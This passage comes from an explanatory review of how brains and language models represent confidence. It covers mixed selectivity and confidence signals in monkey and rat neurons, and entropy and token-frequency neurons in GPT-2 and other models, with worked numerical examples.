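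If the mixed neuron responds half as strongly, m is 0.5 for picture B in context 2. The readout learned from picture B becomes c + 0.5m, with values of 0 and 1.25 and a cut-off of 0.625. For picture A it gives 0 in context 1 and 1 in context 2, both on the correct side. The readout c + p − 4m still solves the exclusive-or problem, although noise in the mixed neuron now has twice the effect. With a slightly bent square, a readout learned from one picture therefore works for the other, and every grouping of the four cases is still possible.

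Bernardi and colleagues found this sort of arrangement in monkeys. The monkeys learned when to hold or release a button for four pictures, and which pictures earned juice. Every 50 to 70 trials, all the rules changed without warning. After a mistake on the first picture, the monkeys did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had inferred the change of context. The eight types of trial can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could learn many of these splits from population activity in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and decoders for context and other task variables also generalised to conditions not used in training. Bernardi and colleagues found similar representations in simulated neural networks.

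Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare in these recordings, but generalisation doesn't require them. Rotating the square in the space of firing rates turns specialised neurons into linear mixtures without changing any distance or angle, so linear decoders generalise exactly as well as before. A confidence probe can therefore transfer well between topics whether the model's neurons are specialised or mixed.

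### The dispute over orbitofrontal cortex

The orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, helps animals weigh up options. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) argue that mixed neurons are not common there, as they should be if mixing were the general rule in frontal cortex. They recorded from rats in a task that combined a perceptual judgment with expected rewards. When they sorted the neurons by their responses, the neurons fell into distinct groups. An earlier version, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex* (2017), matches these groups to variables in a model of the rats' choices, including reward size, decision confidence and a combined measure of value. Hirokawa and colleagues also found that neurons with connections to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, carried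 a sustained signal of combined value. Because this group is defined by its wiring, it is harder to dismiss as an accident of the sorting method.

Others have found similar groups. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, developed an algorithm that tests whether neurons fall into categories by comparing a sorting that uses the task variables with one that ignores them. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports five groups of rat neurons under each of two sorting methods. Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022), in *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, analysed 20,000 neurons in a frontal area that controls movement and found types of response that recurred across mice.

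Such groups show that the mixing isn't random, but the neurons in a group can still be mixed. For example, a hundred neurons that all respond to value and to the chosen side in the same proportion form a group of mixed neurons. The claim that each group encodes a *single* variable therefore needs separate evidence.

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found no sign of specialised neurons among 410 units recorded from two macaques. The monkeys decided whether to keep their gaze fixed for several seconds in return for an offered amount of juice. The units' weights for offer size followed a bell curve, whereas specialisation would have given a few units large weights and most units weights near zero. Units also encoded two or more variables about as often as expected if each variable were assigned independently.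 Yet offer size, choice and expected reward each had their own direction across the population, and a downstream region could read each one with a fixed set of weights. Such a readout closely resembles a linear probe on a language model's activations.

A reanalysis of mouse recordings falls between the two positions. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data from 14 mice that chose between two juices, whose type and amount they could tell by smell. Of 9,347 neurons, 2,708 responded to the task. The team had previously assigned each of these 2,708 neurons to one variable. In the reanalysis, they used L1-penalised regression, which could match each neuron to any combination of seven variables. It selected one variable for 48% of the neurons and two or more for the other 52%.

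Livi and colleagues warn against reading too much into this split, since noise and correlations between the variables affect it. For instance, a mouse usually chooses the more valuable side, so a neuron that tracks only the chosen side could also appear to track the value on that side. Conversely, noise can hide a mixed neuron's weak second response, and the penalty then sets its weight to zero. The count also includes any variable selected at any stage of the trial, so a neuron that tracks an offer early on and the choice later counts as "mixed" even if it encodes one variable at a time. The true share of mixed neurons could therefore be higher or lower than half. The main finding of the earlier analysis still held. Neurons near the surface of the cortex mostly tracked the values of the two juices, and deeper ones mostly tracked the chosen side.

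Whether a neuron counts as specialised also depends on the list of variables. Kimmel and colleagues define expected reward as offer size multiplied by choice, with choice counted as 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. A neuron that tracks expected reward counts as specialised if that variable is on the list, but as nonlinearly mixed if the list contains only offer size and choice. Confidence has the same ambiguity, because it depends on both the evidence and the answer chosen.

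Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024) give such neurons their own category in *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*. They studied 113 neurons in the superior colliculus, a region that helps control eye movements, while two monkeys searched for a rewarded target. Twenty-five neurons specialised in one factor, 13 encoded a combination equivalent to expected value, 13 changed what they encoded within a fraction of a second, and only 4 encoded arbitrary mixtures. The other 58 fitted no category. The researchers tuned the sorting rules by hand, so the exact numbers matter less than the variety within one small region.

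### From brains to language models

Superposition, which comes from having more features than neurons, is only one possible reason for mixed selectivity, and it doesn't fit the prefrontal recordings well. The monkeys in Rigotti and colleagues' study had 24 conditions to represent and far more than 24 neurons. The neurons' nonlinear mixing spread a few variables over many dimensions, which is nearly the opposite of representing many features in a few dimensions. A shortage of neurons doesn't obviously explain concept cells either, since the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons for perhaps 30,000 recognisable objects, though it presumably stores much else.

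The two also differ in that overlap causes interference in superposition, whereas in the exclusive-or example the readout depends on the response to the combination.

The comparison between brains and language models works best for geometry. Linear readouts obey the same mathematics in both, so researchers can apply Bernardi and colleagues' test to a model, for example by training a confidence probe on history questions and testing it on arithmetic. The mathematics of exclusive-or also applies to both. Some of a model's neurons must respond to the combination of confidence and an instruction if the model has to combine them, for example to answer when confident in one setting and only when unsure in another.

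The comparison between brains and language models works less well for individual units. MLP neurons resemble brain cells more than residual stream coordinates do. But Hirokawa and colleagues could identify striatum-projecting neurons by their separate wiring, and MLP neurons have no equivalent because they all write to the same residual stream, although researchers can compare their output weights.

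"High-dimensional" also means different things in brain studies and language models. An experiment with 24 conditions can't reveal more than 24 dimensions, however many the brain uses. A language model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and its training text covers far more than one laboratory task. None of these brain studies removed the specific neurons it had identified, so they show what neurons respond to but not which ones the animal needs. In a language model, researchers can record every neuron, remove any set of them and run the same question again.

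## How single cells and populations signal confidence in animals and people

An animal can't say how sure it is, so researchers infer its confidence from what it does. They usually let it bet on its own judgements, then look for brain activity that predicts the bet.

### Opting out and waiting

In an opt-out task, an animal makes a difficult judgement for a large reward but can sometimes take a smaller, certain reward instead. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, trained two monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a field of dots was moving in. Only some of the dots moved together, and the task was harder when fewer did or when the display was brief. After a delay, the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, and choosing it guaranteed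 a reward about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer.

The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every level of difficulty, they were more accurate when they turned it down than when it was not offered. The same was true when the researchers repeated identical dot patterns. The monkeys therefore seem to have had some sense of how well they had seen the display on that trial, and were not just judging how hard it was.

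*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) points out that an opt-out trial gives the experimenter either a judgement or a bet, never both. An animal might also opt out because its attention or motivation has lapsed. *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues, 2014) argues that lapses can't explain the gain in accuracy, and that a model based on the strength of the evidence predicts the size of that gain well.

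Lak's team avoided the problem by measuring how long a rat would wait for a reward. Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or right, depending on which odour was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived following a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. After a wrong choice nothing happened, and the rat eventually left to start a new trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of correct trials to see how long the rat would wait.

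A rat that wants as much water as possible should leave once staying offers a lower rate of reward than starting again. The value of staying falls over time, because a long wait without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong. The best waiting time is

T = τ ln [ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ]

where C is the rat's confidence as a probability, τ describes the spread of the delays (1.5 seconds here) and k is the average rate of reward in the session. If k is one reward every 15 seconds, a rat that is 60% confident should wait 3.9 seconds and one that is 90% confident should wait 6.6.

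The rats' behaviour fitted this model. For mixtures of intermediate difficulty, they were right more often on trials where they waited longer. With easier mixtures, they waited longer after correct choices but gave up sooner after errors. Noisy perception explains this difference, because a rat that misjudges an easy mixture has usually perceived it as just on the wrong side of the boundary.

Other experiments support waiting time as a measure of confidence. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that waiting time tracks rats' confidence much better than reaction time does. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes a version in which monkeys bet by continuing to press the picture they have chosen.

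### Single neurons that track confidence

In 2008 Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported signs of confidence in single neurons of the rat orbitofrontal cortex. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes the experiment, in which rats sorted odours while the team recorded from the neurons. After a rat had chosen, but before it learned the outcome, firing rates differed between correct choices and errors even when the difficulty was the same. The rat's recent history of rewards didn't explain this difference, but it was explained by a simple model in which two running totals of evidence race to a threshold and the neuron's firing reflects the gap between them when one reaches it.

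*Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* reports that single neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex encode confidence whether the rat is judging smells or sounds. Testing both senses matters because a neuron that tracks confidence in judgements about smells might have nothing to do with confidence in general. The single-neuron account predicts this kind of transfer between senses, but the result doesn't show that the rat depends on any one of these neurons.

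Li and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network*, cite similar evidence from people. In recordings from the medial temporal lobe, the region with the concept cells, some single neurons tracked confidence in a memory and some tracked confidence in a decision. Li and Wang also note that some orbitofrontal neurons in rats fire more when the animal is less sure, so a search limited to neurons whose firing rises with confidence would miss them.

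In the monkey recordings, the signal was less direct. Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. For each neuron, they placed one of the two direction targets in the part of the visual field it responds to. The neuron's firing rate rose as evidence built up for that target and fell as evidence built up for the other. When the monkey later took the sure reward, the rate had settled at an intermediate level before the sure target appeared.

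The rates varied too little from trial to trial for the intermediate average to have come from a mixture of high-rate and low-rate trials.

These neurons are another case of mixed selectivity. Their firing rates reflect both choice and confidence, so they are not confidence neurons in the simplest sense. A high rate and a low rate both mean that the monkey is sure, but of opposite answers. Confidence depends on how far the rate is from the middle, so a linear readout of one neuron's rate would recover the choice but not the confidence.

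Kiani and Shadlen also looked for a separate signal of uncertainty in 19 LIP neurons that respond to the location of the sure target. Until that target appeared, the activity of these neurons didn't predict whether the monkey would choose it.

### How an average can hide confidence

When monkeys can answer as soon as they are ready, the LIP neurons for the chosen target reach about the same average firing rate just before the eye movement, whether the trial is easy or hard. This fits a race between two running totals that ends when one reaches a threshold. Because the winning total is always the same at the end, many theorists have proposed that confidence depends on how far behind the losing total is.

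Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, tested this proposal by reanalysing recordings from many neurons at once. Two monkeys had completed 17,826 trials of the dot task over eight sessions. Each session recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons, for a total of 1,084. The analysis focused on 152 neurons that responded to the location of the left target. A separate memory task had shown that these neurons keep firing while the monkey plans to look there. They represent the winner of the race when the monkey chooses left and the loser when it chooses right.

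The researchers counted each neuron's spikes in a 100-millisecond window that ended 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. For each session they then fitted a logistic regression, which works like a linear probe on a language model:

log [p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the choice was correct and sᵢ is neuron i's standardised spike count. The model's AUROC was 0.72 on held-out trials with left choices, compared with 0.57 for a similar model that used the monkey's eye position. The neurons predicted accuracy better when they represented the winner than when they represented the loser, which is the opposite of what the proposal implies.

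The average had hidden this information because individual neurons departed from it in opposite directions. Zylberberg and Shadlen sorted the neurons into three groups by how their firing varied with the motion, the choice and the response time:

- The first group fired more after strong motion and quick decisions.
- The second group reached about the same rate whatever the motion strength or response time.
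- The third group fired more the longer the decision had taken.

Suppose the first group fires at 24 spikes per second when the choice is probably right and 16 when it is probably wrong, while the third group does the reverse. The signals cancel in the average of the two groups, which is 20 in both cases, but the first group's rate minus the third's is 8 when the choice is probably right and −8 when it is probably wrong.

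In the recordings, the average activities of the first and third groups together predicted accuracy about as well as all the neurons taken individually. A single average over all the neurons predicted it poorly. The population code was simple, since a downstream area would need only two numbers per trial. The neurons' sensitivity to motion strength followed a bell curve centred near zero, so the groups are not distinct types of cell. Kimmel and colleagues found a similar distribution of weights in orbitofrontal cortex.

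The same neurons also predicted which target the monkey would choose, with an AUROC of 0.96, and a single average was enough for this. The weights for choice and for accuracy had an average absolute cosine of 0.25. With about 19 neurons per session, unrelated directions would average nearly 0.2, so the low cosine alone is weak evidence that the two signals differ. Stronger evidence is that the choice direction predicted accuracy with an AUROC of only 0.57.

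The monkeys had no way to report their confidence, so Zylberberg and Shadlen compared the decoded signal with confidence reports from people who had done a similar task. The signal and the reports were both higher for correct choices, stronger motion and faster responses. Both also rose with motion strength on errors, whereas the rats in the odour task waited less after errors on easy mixtures. Lower confidence after errors on easier trials is therefore not a universal test of a confidence signal.

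As with a probe on a language model, successful decoding doesn't show that the monkey uses the information. The signal could also reflect the reward the monkey expects, because a correct choice and a reward nearly always go together in this task. Zylberberg and Shadlen regard single-neuron and population analyses as complementary. They had to identify neurons by their individual responses before they could tell which side of the race the activity represented.

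### Silencing and stimulating brain areas

Lak and colleagues tested whether rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to act on their confidence. On alternate days they infused part of it with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. In the four rats whose infusions were correctly placed, the drug changed neither the accuracy of odour choices nor the average wait across rats. But rats gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after errors, so waiting time became a worse guide to their confidence and to whether they were right.

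The average waiting time did not change, so the rats had probably not become impatient or lost track of time. The effects also depended on the location of the infusion. In three rats with infusions too far to the side, neither accuracy nor waiting changed. In two others, the infusions reached a neighbouring area that processes smell, and accuracy fell.

Four rats is a small sample, and the orbitofrontal cortex does more than track confidence. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* reports that silencing its lateral part in eight mice stopped them from shifting the timing of their responses with context. The drug may therefore have disrupted a more general ability to adjust behaviour to what the animal expects.

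Fetsch and colleagues intervened earlier in the process, passing weak electrical currents through 63 sites in MT and MST, two motion-sensitive areas of monkeys' visual cortex. Neurons near each site responded most strongly to one direction of motion. The monkeys did the dot task with the sure target, and the researchers applied stimulation on half of the trials.

Stimulation made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often, as earlier studies had found, and their bets changed to match. They took the sure reward less often when the dots moved in the preferred direction and more often when the dots moved the other way. Across sites, the shifts in choices and bets had a correlation of 0.87. The monkeys behaved much as if the share of dots moving in the preferred direction had increased by 11 percentage points. In separate sessions, actually adding such motion to the display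 had similar effects.

Stimulation didn't make the monkeys opt out more often overall, so it didn't seem to make them generally unsure. But they could express lower confidence. At eight sites, a current about ten times stronger, which activated neurons with many preferred directions, made them less accurate and more likely to opt out, raising the share of sure choices from 45% to 49%.

The weak current also made the monkeys slightly less likely to opt out when the motion was most ambiguous. Fetsch and colleagues attribute this to extra noise, which more often pushed the accumulated evidence out of the middle range where the monkeys opted out. Noise can therefore raise confidence while making decisions less accurate.

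*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* describes a later experiment that used light to suppress MT neurons instead of stimulating them. Suppression temporarily biased both the monkeys' choices and their confidence. The effects may have faded because other neurons compensated.

None of these interventions targeted only confidence-tuned cells. Muscimol silences the neurons it reaches regardless of what they respond to, and an electrical current activates many neighbouring neurons. The results in rats would look the same whether ten dedicated neurons in the silenced area represented confidence or thousands represented it together. To show that dedicated cells are necessary, researchers would have to silence them while leaving their neighbours active.

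### First-order and second-order accounts

Confidence is a direct readout of the signal that produces the decision on a *first-order* account, and the result of a separate process evaluating that signal on a *second-order* account. Either could involve a few neurons or a large population. Researchers have interpreted one language model's confidence signal as second-order.

Kiani and Shadlen favour the first-order account. In their model, confidence depends on the accumulated evidence and the time it took to accumulate. A given total is less convincing if it took longer to reach, because slow accumulation suggests weak motion. They fitted the model's three parameters to the rate of opting out and to accuracy on trials without the sure target. The model then predicted accuracy on the trials where monkeys declined the sure target, with an R² of 0.95. It can therefore explain the monkeys' bets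 without a separate monitoring process.

The stimulation results fit this account but don't exclude the other. The current changed the evidence before it reached the decision stage, so a separate evaluation of the decision signal would have changed as well.

Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex changed the rats' waiting but not their choices, which is easier to explain with a second-order process. Lak and colleagues describe the region's role as second-order, but think that other areas probably compute choice and confidence together and then pass the result on. If so, muscimol may have prevented the rats from using a confidence signal that was still intact elsewhere.

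Yeung and Summerfield raise a different problem for the simplest first-order models, which fix confidence at the moment of choice. People sometimes change their minds afterwards. In one experiment, volunteers reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets, and the dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved. Some volunteers still switched targets on the way, more often from wrong to right than the reverse. They must have been using evidence that they had already seen but not finished processing. This shows that confidence can develop after a choice, but it doesn't require a second evaluator, because the same running total of evidence could keep accumulating.

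Some recordings of human brain activity suggest processing specific to confidence. *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* identifies a pattern of electrical activity that tracked errors in the evidence behind people's confidence ratings. The pattern matched errors estimated from a model of those ratings better than errors estimated from a model of the decisions alone.

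A second-order process can track confidence while the decision is still being made. In Li and Wang's simulated network, two groups of neurons compete to make the decision while a third group receives equal input from both and tracks confidence. Firing in the third group triggers a delayed inhibitory current. On easy trials, the decision neurons' activity rises too quickly for the inhibition to keep up, so the confidence neurons are firing faster when the decision is made. Simply adding the activity of the two decision groups didn't reproduce the usual relationship between confidence, difficulty and errors.

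There is much evidence that confidence can vary independently of choice. *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* cites experiments that changed people's confidence without changing their accuracy. But this doesn't require a separate evaluation of the choice. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained artificial neural networks to classify images and to predict whether each classification was right. Like people, the networks were more confident when an image had both a stronger signal and more noise, though their accuracy was the same.

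The networks still used one internal decision variable for both tasks, and the bias depended on the images used in training. Sharing a variable was easy because the classification and the confidence score came from the same encoder. Brains may be organised differently, but the networks show that a first-order system can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy that seems to come from a second process.

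## Entropy neurons: final-layer neurons that flatten or sharpen predictions

The best evidence that single neurons can affect a language model's confidence comes from the last MLP layer, where a few neurons make the next-token probabilities flatter or sharper, usually without changing which token is most likely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) named them entropy neurons, and Stolfo and colleagues worked out most of the mechanism later that year. Their results show that one neuron can strongly affect output entropy, but not that any neuron represents whether an answer is right.

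### How one neuron can shrink every logit

Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov noticed entropy neurons in 2023 and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. The neurons were puzzling at first because they have unusually large output weights but seem to barely change the relative sizes of the logits, which is all that a last-layer neuron can affect. Training normally penalises large weights, so these should survive only if they reduce the model's errors in some other way.

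They do so through the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. For a vector with a mean of zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length. Suppose the vector has length 10 and leads to logits of 4, 2 and 0. A neuron then adds a vector of length 17.3, at right angles to the first and along a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much. The added part has no effect on the logits, and the original part is now half as large:

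| | Length | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron's output | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| With the neuron's output | 20 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |

The entropy almost doubles, and the top token stays the same. Raising a model's temperature setting from 1 to 2 has the same effect, but a neuron can vary the size of the effect from token to token.

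The example also shows why the output weights have to be large. A neuron with an activation of 5 needs output weights of length 3.46 to add 17.3. With weights a tenth as long, it would lengthen the vector only to 10.15 and shrink the logits by about 1.5%.

A neuron can sharpen predictions in the same way. If the residual stream already has a component along the ignored direction, a neuron that writes in the opposite direction shortens the vector, which enlarges the logits. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports one such "anti-entropy" neuron, which lowers both the divisor and the average entropy.

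### The directions that the unembedding ignores

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found them by applying singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix, which turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. The matrix's shape doesn't guarantee such directions, and every direction could easily have affected the output. The decomposition gives 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a push along it changes the logits. These values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th, and the team calls the subspace formed by the last dozen or so directions an effective null space.

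For each neuron, they then calculated how much of its output falls in that subspace:

ρ = (length of the part of w_out in the null space) / (length of w_out)

With 12 null-space directions out of 768, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into the null space, which would give them a ρ close to 1.

The null space may be partly a by-product of dropout, a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero and so encourages a network to store information redundantly. The researchers compared two versions of a small Pythia model that differed only in whether training used dropout, and the smallest singular values were noticeably lower in the version with dropout. Entropy neurons may therefore be more common in models trained with dropout, though they could also occur in models trained without it.

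Direct logit attribution, a standard way of studying neurons, would miss this mechanism. It multiplies a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix and treats the divisor as fixed, so the result is close to zero for a neuron that works by changing the divisor.

### Testing the role of normalisation

To check the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues measured each neuron's effect in two ways. They averaged out its activation and recorded how much the model's loss changed, where the loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the *total effect*. They then did the same while holding the divisor at its original value, which gives the *direct effect*. The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

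1 − direct effect / total effect

In the example above, removing the neuron's output while holding the divisor fixed would leave the logits at 2, 1 and 0, so the direct effect would be zero and the share would be 1.

The team compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, chosen by their weights alone, with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, which in some cases was only a small fraction of it. The random neurons were not matched for weight size, so the comparison is less strict, because larger outputs change the divisor more. But across the whole layer, the neurons with the highest ρ had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalisation, as the explanation predicts.

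The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. The share of the neurons' effect that takes this route was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must take another route.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing it. They replaced the varying divisor in each of GPT-2's normalisation steps with a constant, one step at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each change. In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the output of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss. Doing the same in the altered model had no effect, even though those three neurons still ranked highest by their weights. The effect also shrank, but did not disappear, in a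 copy retrained with its normalisation intact, so retraining explains only part of the change.

The altered model was also overconfident. Its average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons is only part of the reason, since removing normalisation also affected the rest of the network. Entropy neurons are useful to GPT-2 Medium but far from essential, because the altered model still predicted text nearly as well as before. Its loss was 0.03 to 0.14 higher than that of the best comparison model, depending on the test text.

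### Hedging on repeated text

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is 11.2378, neuron 2378 in layer 11 (the last layer, counting from zero). When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value, the loss fell slightly on tokens where the model was right and rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model incorrectly gave a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity kept the loss from being even higher.

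In the three-token example, flattening the probabilities raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.41 if the top token is correct, and lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the least likely token is correct. If the least likely token is correct whenever the top one is wrong, flattening lowers the average loss only when the top token is wrong more than 13% of the time. The original probabilities gave the least likely token under 2%, so flattening helps only if the model was overconfident before it.

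Repetition makes models especially confident, because they can predict the second copy of a passage from the first. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once. In the second copy, the model's loss and entropy dropped, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activity substantially. The researchers then capped one neuron at a time at its average activation from the first copy. Capping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so this neuron had been making the predictions much less confident.

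This is a very large effect for one of the layer's 3,072 neurons, although the 70% is relative to an already low entropy. The effect was smaller in natural text, where capping the neuron reduced entropy by up to 20% in 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated six-token phrase.

The six neurons do not all have the same effect. Capping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two neurons seem to sharpen predictions during repetition. Neuron 11.2870 is most active in the first few tokens of a repeat, when whether the text will keep repeating is least certain. For example, a second "Mr." in a story that has mentioned Mr. Smith may introduce someone else.

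Earlier layers activate these neurons. An *induction head* is a part of an attention block that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model predict the token that followed it. The researchers disabled such heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text, as they often do when idle. Disabling one head in layer 5 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect.

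They also replaced the output of the layer 5 head with its average over repeated text. This removes information about the particular token but keeps what all repetitions have in common. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating.

That signal isn't enough by itself, because the same substitution in the first copy barely activated the neurons. The induction heads also act indirectly. For most of the six neurons, the heads' direct contribution to the input often pushes the activation down, so later layers must convert it into something that pushes the activation up. A single neuron has the final effect on entropy, but several layers help determine when it is active.

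Since induction heads copy text, entropy neurons might also restrain copying. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that contradict what a model has learned. One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, then repeated the sentence without its ending. Phi-1.5 completed it with "English", but switched to "Japanese" when the researchers set 12 entropy neurons to their average activations.

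Such switches were rare. Ablating the entropy neurons changed 0.4% of answers that had matched the model's own knowledge to the one in the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random sets of 12 neurons. The effect was clearer for answers that had matched neither source, of which 2.5% became copies of the prompt's answer, against 0.3% for random sets. Across all changes of source, ablating the entropy neurons had more effect than about 99% of random ablations in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91% to 93% in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B.

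Dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which one is largest, so the switches must have another cause, such as the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits, or constants that some models add after the division. The claim that entropy neurons don't change the answer is therefore only approximately true.

### Token frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found a second group, called *token frequency neurons*. When the context gives few clues about the next token, a reasonable fallback is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A token frequency neuron raises or lowers each logit in proportion to the logarithm of that token's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from this fallback.

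Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the context alone gives them logits of 0, 0 and 2. The probabilities are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, with an entropy of 0.67. Adding the log frequencies to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45 and raises the entropy to 1.04. Adding 1.5 times the log frequencies would make the most common token the model's top prediction. A token frequency neuron can therefore change the model's answer more easily than an entropy neuron can.

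The researchers tested these neurons much as before. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, restored the part of the logits that follows token frequency, and measured how much of the neuron's effect remained. In Pythia 410M, restoring that part greatly reduced the effect of five selected neurons. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B had similar neurons, and about 60% of their effect came through that part of the logits.

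One neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet it moves the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. Someone looking only at the neuron's output weights would therefore misjudge its effect on confidence.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are just one way of moving the residual stream along a single direction. They found the direction without running the model, by searching for the vector that the unembedding matrix converts most nearly into the log frequencies of all tokens. If the final residual stream contains λ times this vector, then

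probability of a token ∝ (its frequency)^λ × (support from the context)

In the three-token example, adding the log frequencies raises λ from 0 to 1. In Llama models, λ fell as the models read more of a coherent passage, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. Changing λ by hand moved Llama-3.2-3B's predictions steadily towards or away from the general frequencies, while changes of the same size along random directions did not.

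Liu and colleagues describe this direction as a population code because no single coordinate of the residual stream dominates it. The ten largest coordinates account for 15% to 34% of its squared length in Llama and Pythia models, and 52% to 86% in Gemma and Qwen models. These figures describe coordinates rather than neurons, so they don't measure how many neurons normally write to the direction.

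### After post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant, but often leaves the model overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated whether changes to entropy neurons could be the reason. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and from these picked the ten with the most even effect across all logits.

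Post-training barely changed these neurons. The base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B shared eight to ten of the ten entropy neurons examined in each. For the shared neurons, a measure combining weight size and evenness differed between versions by less than 2% of its typical value. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the gap in confidence between base and post-trained models.

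This is good evidence that post-training leaves the neurons' output weights largely unchanged, but a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is. Baroni and colleagues found that the copy of GPT-2 Medium with intact normalisation kept the same top three entropy neurons after retraining, but replacing their activations with their averages had a much smaller effect than in the original model.

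The choice of neurons is another weakness. Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write mostly into the null space have relatively small output weights, so a search limited to large weights could miss them in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating entropy neurons in both versions of a model and comparing the effects on entropy would be more informative.

Post-training seems to change how strongly a model relies on the token frequency direction. Liu and colleagues compared base models with 13 versions trained further on reasoning or mathematics. In 12 of the 13, λ moved closer to zero, by between 2.5% and 79%. They did not test whether this makes the models overconfident.

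### Recurring neurons in larger models

All these experiments on entropy neurons used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with up to 30 billion, but looked at a broader group they call Rosetta neurons, which recur in independently trained models. They ran two models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and counted a neuron from each as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated partner.

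The number of matches grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so their share of the total falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

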